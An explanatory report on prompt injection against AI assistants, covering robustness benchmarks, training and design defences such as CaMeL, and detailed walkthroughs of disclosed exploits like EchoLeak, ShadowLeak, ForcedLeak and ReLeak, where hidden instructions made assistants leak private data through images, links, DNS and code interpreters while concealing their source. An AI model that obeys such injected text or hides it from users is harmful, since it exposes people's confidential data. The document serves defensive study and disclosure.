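Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, uses 1,130 attacks from 28 new scenarios. The company adopted this benchmark after its models had scored near the maximum on an older one for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses 1,810 attacks from two rounds. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of its own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists some of the results:

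| Model | Anthropic, July | OpenAI, September | Gray Swan, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | | |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | | | 94.3% |

Only figures in the same column are roughly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two columns and did worse in OpenAI's test than in Anthropic's, presumably because the attacks were different. The rates for GPT-6 Astra (8.5%) and Claude Opus 5 (2.0%) come from different columns, so they can't be compared to conclude that attackers are about four times as likely to succeed against GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% in Anthropic's test gives a rough estimate of 6% for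 GPT-6 Astra. This assumes that the ratio would stay the same with other attacks, which nobody has tested.

Even results in the same column are hard to compare, because the safeguards may have differed between models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested competitors through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Any such safeguards should have favoured the competitors, so they do not explain Claude's lead. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards switched on.

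A fixed set of attacks also favours models that contestants did not attack directly. Anthropic warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable with the others, because that model was a target in the contest that produced the attacks. A newer model faces only attacks written for other models, and the earlier contest showed that such attacks transfer poorly to the most robust models. Anthropic reduced this bias by choosing attacks that worked on many models, but the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 may still underestimate what people could achieve by targeting that model directly.

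Gray Swan's tracker is the most independent of the three sources because the company pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also evaluates models privately for the laboratories. Claude models came close behind Gemini 4 Argon in the tracker, and open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Google had the most vulnerable model in the 2025 contest and the most robust one in the tracker a year later, which suggests how fast a developer can improve.

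### Tests that cannot be compared across companies

Developers also run their own tests, with attacks they do not share. OpenAI's main test uses GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21% of these indirect attacks, down from 3.77% for its predecessor. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train GPT-6 Astra, which may have made it better at resisting GPT-Red than human attackers. The 8.5% from Gray Swan's attacks is a useful check, although it covers 15 attempts instead of one.

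The success rate of a single attempt against the same model can vary widely with the quality of the attacks. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of all attempts in the contest succeeded, compared with 2.5% of the attacks that had already worked on some model and 4.7% of the strong attacks in the benchmark that The Decoder reports.

Anthropic's system card shows how much the result depends on the kind of application. For software work and for operating a screen, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts per scenario. For web browsing, the attacks came from professional testers, with 10 attempts in each of 129 environments. These are the results with reasoning and without extra safeguards. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did:

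| Model | Software work | Operating a screen | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |

Claude Mythos 5 was nearly as robust as Claude Sonnet 5 in software work, but in web browsing, attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often. A business that chose Claude Mythos 5 for a browsing assistant because of its software score would have badly underestimated the risk, at least if it ran the model without safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no browsing attack on the model succeeded.

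The results for Claude Opus 5 also show why an average success rate is not enough. Attacks on it succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in software work and in operating a screen. But the attacker broke about a third of the software scenarios and only one of the 14 screen scenarios, with about 15 successful attempts. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at that rate would have broken about two-thirds of the scenarios in both tests. An owner whose application resembled that one screen scenario would face a success rate of about 7.5% per attempt, rather than the average of 0.54%.

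The software figures are also limited because the automated attacker had adapted to earlier models on the same 40 scenarios, but not to Claude Opus 5. In the screen test, it did adapt to the model under attack.

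## Tests of defences for applications

A company can defend an application against injection by using a model whose developer has trained it to refuse injected instructions, by marking or filtering the text entering or leaving the model, or by limiting what the model can do if an injection succeeds. The Gray Swan contest mostly tested the effect of training, because the organisers had the developers' filters switched off.

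### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so that a stranger's text has as much power as the owner's. It proposes training models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict, much as real operating systems give programs different levels of privilege. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this first version had three levels, and GPT-3.5 was trained on artificial examples of such conflicts.

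The method depends on the application labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more weight to anything with a privileged label. If the pump manufacturer's software pasted a supplier's email into the clerk's message instead of marking it as a tool result, the training would help the attacker.

*SecAlign* (2024) uses preference training. Each example consists of an input $x$ that contains an injected instruction, a good answer $y_w$ that carries out only the user's request, and a bad answer $y_l$ that obeys the injection. Training reduces

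$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gives it, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The quantity falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one.

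*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applies this training to larger open models. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, it gives these results:

| Model | Tasks completed, before and after training | Attack success, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3%, 42.3% | 3.4%, 0.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.7%, 54.6% | 4.9%, 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7%, 87.6% | 26.7%, 2.2% |

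The training reduced the share of tasks completed by about two percentage points at most. Before the training, the most capable model was the easiest to attack, perhaps because the others often lacked the skill to do what the attacker wanted. But the tests used fixed attacks that nobody had adapted to the training.

### Marking and filtering text

Some defences change the model's context rather than the model itself. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to help the model identify its source. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes DataFilter, in which a separate model receives both the request and the untrusted text, and tries to remove instructions from it while keeping what the task needs.

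An injection classifier is usually a small model trained on ordinary texts and known attacks. If it flags a text, the application blocks the text or returns a standard refusal. But an injection can look like routine business. An email telling the pump manufacturer to follow a new invoicing procedure might be an attack or a real notice from a supplier. A classifier strict enough to block every attack of this kind would also block many real notices.

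### What happened when attackers adapted

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

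Ten of the defences target prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | over 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tunes the model on examples of injection | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | over 90% each |
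| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are designed to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them 96% to 100% of the time.

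The researchers used a contest with more than 500 people and automated methods that improved an attack over many rounds. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers allowed a lot of computing, and the automated attack on the classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score, which a dishonest supplier would not have. The tests used different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is better than MELON. The results do show that a defence's success against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, although combining several did not stop their own attacks.

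Training has probably improved since then. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training against attacks made models meaningfully robust only when developers kept generating new attacks during training. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red to train GPT-6 Astra is closer to this method than to training on a fixed list of attacks, and the newest models do better on contest attacks. But this improvement doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attacks. Dziemian and colleagues included a SecAlign model with 70 billion weights among the 13 models in the 2025 contest, and contestants successfully attacked all 13.

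### Why the cure for SQL injection does not transfer

David C applies his comparison with SQL injection to these defences, arguing that training, detection and marking all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. They can reduce the risk but may never remove it, so language models may be unsuitable for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

He advises putting the main safeguards in ordinary software. He cites a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. The pump manufacturer would not let a stranger search its contracts, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to search them either. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

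Some researchers reply that the surrounding software can separate instructions from data even if the model cannot. David C himself points to two papers from 2025 that take this approach, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a business can still automate under the restrictions it imposes.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without seeing what they contain.

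This prevents an injection from adding actions, but the quarantined model can still return a false value. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send a document to the buyer named in an email. An instruction hidden in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The plan would stay the same, but the document would go to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, adds labels that record where data came from and who may receive it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the steps, which would work like this at the pump manufacturer:

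1. The privileged model turns the clerk's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the buyer's address, fetches the document and sends it. The model writes this without having seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it calls the quarantined model, which must return something in the format of an email address.
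3. The interpreter labels every value, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. The address came from an outsider's email, so it is untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. If the policy allows documents to go only to known addresses, the interpreter stops and asks the clerk.

For a value $c$ computed from $a$ and $b$, the rule for inheriting labels is

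$$\text{sources}(c) = \text{sources}(a) \cup \text{sources}(b), \qquad \text{readers}(c) = \text{readers}(a) \cap \text{readers}(b)$$

A summary of two contracts therefore counts as coming from both suppliers, and only people allowed to read both contracts may receive it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this kind of protection. If the software labels data as untrusted, changing that data can't change any value that the software still labels as trusted. But the company has to choose the right policy. The policy in the paper's example requires the subject and body of an email to be trusted but accepts a recipient address taken from an untrusted message, so it would not protect the clerk's document.

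*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo and completes about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of completed tasks as comparatively modest. CaMeL's developers do not claim to have solved the problem. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users who are asked for approval too often may start approving everything. CaMeL also can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks", because the steps would have to come from untrusted text.

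CaMeL works much like the cure for SQL injection, because it fixes the program before the data arrives. But it can still pass on false data, just as a database that correctly separates commands from values will still store a false account number.

### Extending CaMeL to screens and groups of agents

Agents that operate a computer normally look at the screen before every action, which CaMeL's planner must not do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner instead writes one long program in advance, with branches for the different things the screen might show. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another model call checks whether the description meets an expected condition, such as a login page being open. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches,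 compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks.

The researchers report that this design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them at least once in five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the protected agent, since the unprotected agent might also fail some of those tasks on a second try. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

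An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped this attack for simple banners but not for more elaborate ones. A second model could not reliably recognise the false notices without also interfering with legitimate tasks. Policies like CaMeL's are hard to apply here because the same click might log in to one page and delete data on another.

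A different problem arises when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to search a database and another to send messages. CaMeL protected each agent separately. The coordinator correctly stored the database result as untrusted data, but then included a summary of it in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read an injection from the database and added a step to email the attacker.

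The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels on the data. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate is probably so low because few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the gap. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the drop was modest for the strongest of the five models. The tests used no data policies, so they do not measure protection against false values.

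*CaMeLoT* (2026) deals with rules about a whole run, which are hard to express in CaMeL because it checks one tool call at a time. The pump manufacturer might require that a clerk eventually hear about every queued payment. In temporal logic, the notation that *CaMeLoT* adds, the rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{payment queued} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{clerk notified})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every point" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some later point".

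### Simpler rules for limiting an agent

A company that can't build such an interpreter can still restrict its agents. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person must supervise it or another reliable check must be in place. For example, an email assistant could read strangers' messages and the user's inbox, but send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

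Meta warns that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it, and that the rule does not cover less serious results such as false statements in an answer. But when an assistant prepares payments, a false statement to the clerk could cost as much as a harmful action.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, offer more detailed designs. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable guarantees, so they restrict each agent to a narrower job. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns:

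| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for that document |
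| Dual LLM | The planner refers to extracted text only by name | Falsify the extracted value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside text, as in CaMeL | Change data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that came before the removal |

Several patterns prevent new actions but still let false data through. In one example, an assistant that searches for invoices may count a malicious file as an invoice, but the file can't make the assistant email other files.

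### Protecting the supplier-payment assistant

The pump manufacturer's assistant has all three properties listed in Meta's Rule of Two. It reads outsiders' emails, has access to confidential contracts, and can send messages and queue payments. It therefore needs supervision under the rule.

The company could divide the work so that no model has all these permissions:

| Component | What it can read | What it can do |
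|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader (a model) | One email and its attachments | Return the supplier number, order number, invoice number and amount in fixed formats |
| Payment check (ordinary software) | Those four values, the agreed price and the supplier register | Queue a payment to the account in the register |
| Reply writer (a model) | The supplier's email and the status of its invoice | Draft a reply to the supplier's registered address |

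The payment check would apply a rule such as

$$\text{queue payment} \iff \text{amount} \le \text{agreed price} \;\wedge\; \text{account} = \text{registered account} \;\wedge\; \text{invoice unpaid}$$

The assistant's system instructions forbid it to exceed the agreed price, but an injection might override them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to the action, so the payment system itself should reject any amount above the agreed price. That price should be the figure staff entered when they signed the contract, not one that a model extracted from an annex the supplier wrote.

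This design would stop the attacks described earlier. A hidden line in an invoice with another account number would have no effect, because the reader has no field for an account number. An instruction to email a competitor's prices would fail because neither model can open the contracts. However, an invoice with an unusual discount or a combined order would have to go to a clerk.

A person should approve the release of money, a change to a supplier's bank details, a new supplier, a new contract and any message to an unregistered address. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a document-signing subscription to continue its work. The vendor and the amount might be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to sign a contract. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions, so routine steps such as reading an invoice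 should not need approval. The approval screen should show the amount, the account and the source of each, taken directly from the payment system, not from a model's summary.

The same limits would help against a poisoned model. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that works without an injected instruction, so separating the plan from the data would not stop it if the planner had the backdoor. But a payment rule enforced by ordinary software would still apply, whatever the model outputs.

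These defences do not stop a false bank detail in data that the company allows. Suppose a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a polite notice of a new account. The notice contains no instruction to the model, so training the model to refuse injected instructions or filtering them out does not help. CaMeL would label the account number as untrusted and ask the clerk to approve it, but the clerk would see a familiar supplier and might agree. Once the account number is in the register, every later payment to it passes the check. The clerk should therefore confirm any change by calling the supplier on a phone number that the company had on file before the notice arrived.

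## Flaws demonstrated in commercial products

Companies that sell AI assistants already use some of these defences, such as injection classifiers and filters on the assistant's output. Security researchers test the defences by attacking the finished product. If an attack works, they report it privately, wait for the vendor to fix the flaw, and then publish a description. Many of these flaws have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

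A published flaw proves that the attack worked on a real product with the vendor's safeguards switched on, but not that a criminal ever used it, and a single demonstration does not give a success rate. The discoverers also often sell security products. Aim Security, which found EchoLeak, ended its report by promoting its own guardrails. The technical steps in such reports are easier to trust than the claims about the flaw's importance, because the vendor has usually confirmed the flaw by fixing it.

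### EchoLeak, from the email to the attacker's server

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how Aim's researchers extracted private data with a single message. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, later matched each step to the safeguard it got past. The attack worked like this:

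1. The attacker sends a plain text email. It contains instructions phrased as a routine request to the employee and never mentions an AI system, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot's search finds part of the email and places it in the context, next to the company's own documents.
3. The instructions tell the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
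4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers. But Markdown, the notation in which it formats text, has two ways of writing a link, and the filter recognised only the one that puts the address right after the link's text. The attacker asks for the other.
5. A link would still need a click, so the attacker asks for an image, which the employee's browser tries to load automatically.
6. The browser may load images only from a list of approved domains. The attacker's domain is not on the list, but Microsoft Teams is, and a Teams preview service fetches any address that it receives. The browser contacts Teams, and Teams passes the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

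The email also told its reader not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not reveal where the instructions came from. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, although the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. To make this likely, Aim's researchers wrote a long email with many sections, gave each a heading that presented it as a guide to a different workplace topic, such as parental or other leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. When Copilot split the email into chunks, each chunk could match a different question. The researchers had also considered a subtler method, which was to change random characters in copies of the same text so that the copies would get very different vectors. With an OpenAI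 encoder, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7. But they didn't know which encoder Copilot used, and the headings were enough in their demonstration.

Several of these steps exploited ordinary web weaknesses. The link filter was incomplete, and the list of approved domains included a service that could contact any other domain. Getting a trusted server to make a request for an attacker is called server-side request forgery, a problem familiar long before language models. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Reddy and Gujral also count mixing outsiders' emails with internal files as a failure of access control. A design like CaMeL would have kept the email from adding a step to the assistant's plan.

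The attack could extract anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mail and files. The attacker did not have to know what information the company had, because the attack instructed Copilot to choose the most sensitive item.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, finished them on its own servers in May, and published its advisory on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, states that nobody had exploited the flaw, and tells customers they need not do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and the second kind of link from incoming outside content. They add that Microsoft reportedly let companies stop Copilot from using outside emails in some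 contexts. That would be a stronger protection, but Copilot could then no longer answer questions about a supplier's email.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw of its kind in a major AI product. Willison (2025) describes it as an extension of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be correct, because Ravia distinguishes EchoLeak from earlier attacks that needed a user to point the chatbot at a malicious document or gave the attacker much less choice of which data to steal.

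### The same attack in other products

The ForcedLeak attack reached Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records, through a public web form. The form, called Web-to-Lead, lets anyone send a company an enquiry, which Salesforce stores as a record. Willison (2025) explains that instructions placed in an enquiry took effect when an employee asked the agent about it. Along with some harmless questions, the instructions included requests for the email addresses of other potential customers and for an image whose web address contained the answer.

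Salesforce also allowed images only from approved domains, but one domain on its list had expired, and the researchers registered it. Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in lists of training images. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.4 and that Noma Security told Salesforce about it on 28 July 2025. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had taken back control of the domain and restricted the agents' output to a list of trusted addresses, a feature it calls Trusted URLs. Noma sells a security platform for AI agents and had recently raised $100 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

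Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that looks up and combines many sources, when the user has connected it to Gmail. The attacker sends an email with instructions in tiny or white text. When the agent reads the inbox for a research task, it follows them and sends private data to the attacker from OpenAI's own servers, where the user's company cannot see it leave. A rule about image addresses or a company's network monitor might stop the request in EchoLeak, which began in the employee's browser, but neither can stop one that starts in OpenAI's data centre. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI repaired it in early August.

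Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a one-click attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link whose address contained a prompt, which Copilot then carried out. Copilot's safeguard against leaks checked only the first request, so the attacker had Copilot do everything twice. The prompt also made Copilot fetch further instructions from the attacker's server. The attacker could therefore base each question on the last answer, even after the victim had closed the chat, and nobody could tell from the link what data the attacker wanted. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The Hacker News reports that the flaw did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

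Probably the most serious business case from the second half of 2026 is again in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reports three zero-click attacks found by the team behind EchoLeak, which now belongs to Cato Networks, another seller of AI security products. The researchers had AI agents write and test the malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a business requirement, as TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes from their findings. Each attack began with an email and had its own way out:

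- Copilot put the data in an image address. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched the image and so passed the data to the attacker.
- Copilot wrote a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it. One of Microsoft's background services then visited the link, even if the employee had already ended the chat.
- Copilot ran a short program in its code interpreter that sent the data straight to the attacker. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out that Microsoft's documentation said the interpreter blocked outgoing traffic.

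Each of the three flaws was enough for an attack by itself, and the researchers did not combine them. They reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter (CVE-2026-78501, severity 8.6) on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November.

| Flaw and product | Way in | Data within reach | Way out | What the victim does | Repaired |
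|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Mail, files and chats in Copilot's context | Image address, passed on by Teams | Asks Copilot a question | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Email | Gmail inbox | Request from OpenAI's servers | Starts a research task that uses Gmail | August 2025 |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Public web form | Customer records | Image address on an expired domain | Asks about the enquiry | September 2025 |
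| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Link containing a prompt | Personal details and recently used files | Requests to the attacker's server | Clicks once | January 2026 |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Whatever the employee may open | Bing, a document service or the code interpreter | Asks Copilot for something routine | September to November 2026 |

### Untrusted text, private data and a way out

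These attackers left the underlying model unchanged and exploited an application that read text from outsiders, had access to private data and could send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and it largely overlaps with the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

A company can easily overlook how data might leave its systems. Displaying an image, previewing a link and scanning a saved file all involve requests to a web address, and the address can contain data. Copilot could not send emails by itself when Aim attacked it, so a list of its tools might have wrongly suggested that it could not contact an outsider. The Hacker News lists a flaw in Claude for Excel that let data out through a spreadsheet formula. It also mentions GeminiJack, in which an attacker hid instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email to reach a company's data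 through Google's Gemini Enterprise.

Asking the user to approve each action protects them only if the request describes the action truthfully. The Hacker News also lists an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which the attacker manipulates the confirmation prompt so that the user approves malicious code. It worked on the programming assistants Claude Code and Copilot Chat in the editor VS Code.

### Repairs and the variants that followed

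Researchers later found new attacks on all the vendors in the table. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses did not stop SalesBleed, which the security company Zenity published in September 2026. The instructions arrived through the same web form as in ForcedLeak. According to Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the attack got past the list through the domain name system (DNS). Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in this system, and the request eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore read data placed in the requested name, even if no page loads.

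Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes, but the agent's search tool could also reach other records, such as contacts. Salesforce finished the repair on 18 August, about two months after Zenity reported the problem. Blocking the route by which data leaves doesn't delete instructions already in the records, so after ForcedLeak, Salesforce advised customers to check their stored enquiries for unusual submissions.

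Radware followed ShadowLeak with ZombieAgent, another attack on ChatGPT. The attacker's email listed ready-made web addresses, one for each letter, digit and space, and the agent spelled out the data by visiting the address for each character in turn. With the English alphabet, this takes $26 + 10 + 1 = 37$ addresses. A 20-digit account number would need 20 visits, but no address would contain any of the stolen data. A rule that stops the agent from adding data to an address would therefore not prevent the attack.

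ZombieAgent could also store instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so the attack continued in later conversations. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, memory was on by default, and users could connect ChatGPT to services including Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. OpenAI fixed this flaw in December 2025.

The business version of Copilot was later found to have the same entry point that Reprompt had used. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how one click on a Microsoft link could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* lists the three weaknesses involved as prompt injection, server-side request forgery through Bing, and a race condition in the software that cleans Copilot's output. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.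 Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by June 2026, but ReLeak's image route used Bing again. In August, Varonis published CoSnitch, another attack on the consumer version of Copilot. United Nations University's advice on CoSnitch includes checking Copilot's memory every month for planted instructions.

Two teams also found flaws in Copilot's code interpreter. In early 2026, Rubrik, a data security company, found that a document the victim uploaded could make Copilot break out of the isolated environment where it runs code. That environment had no internet connection, but the machine underneath it did. The attacker could then send requests to the victim's Copilot from elsewhere and read the answers, while the victim saw only a normal reply about the document. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April and paid Rubrik $48,000, according to a Japanese report on HeadTopics. A few months later, the ReLeak team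 found other ways to send data out of the interpreter.

These repairs blocked the published attacks. But most of them closed one particular route for getting data out and left the model able to follow instructions in outside text, so the next team only had to find another route. Cato's researchers complain of "too little progress" since EchoLeak. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but their explanation is plausible, since each new thing Copilot can do may add another route.

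The number of variants is a poor measure of which vendor is worst. Researchers tend to return to products they already know, and Microsoft is an attractive target because of its large customer base and rewards like Rubrik's. A product with no published flaws may simply have had less attention.

### Why severity scores differ

A severity score describes how much harm a flaw could do and how easy it would be to exploit. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, version 3.1 of the standard formula adds the two:

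$$6.42\,\big[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big] + 8.22 \cdot V \cdot K \cdot P \cdot U$$

The first term covers the loss of confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$). In the second, $V$ is higher for an attack over the internet, $K$ for a simple attack, and $P$ for one that needs no account. $U$ is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to act. For a simple remote attack that exposes data without changing it, the two possible scores are

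$$6.42 \times 0.56 + 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 7.5$$

$$6.42 \times 0.56 + 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 6.5$$

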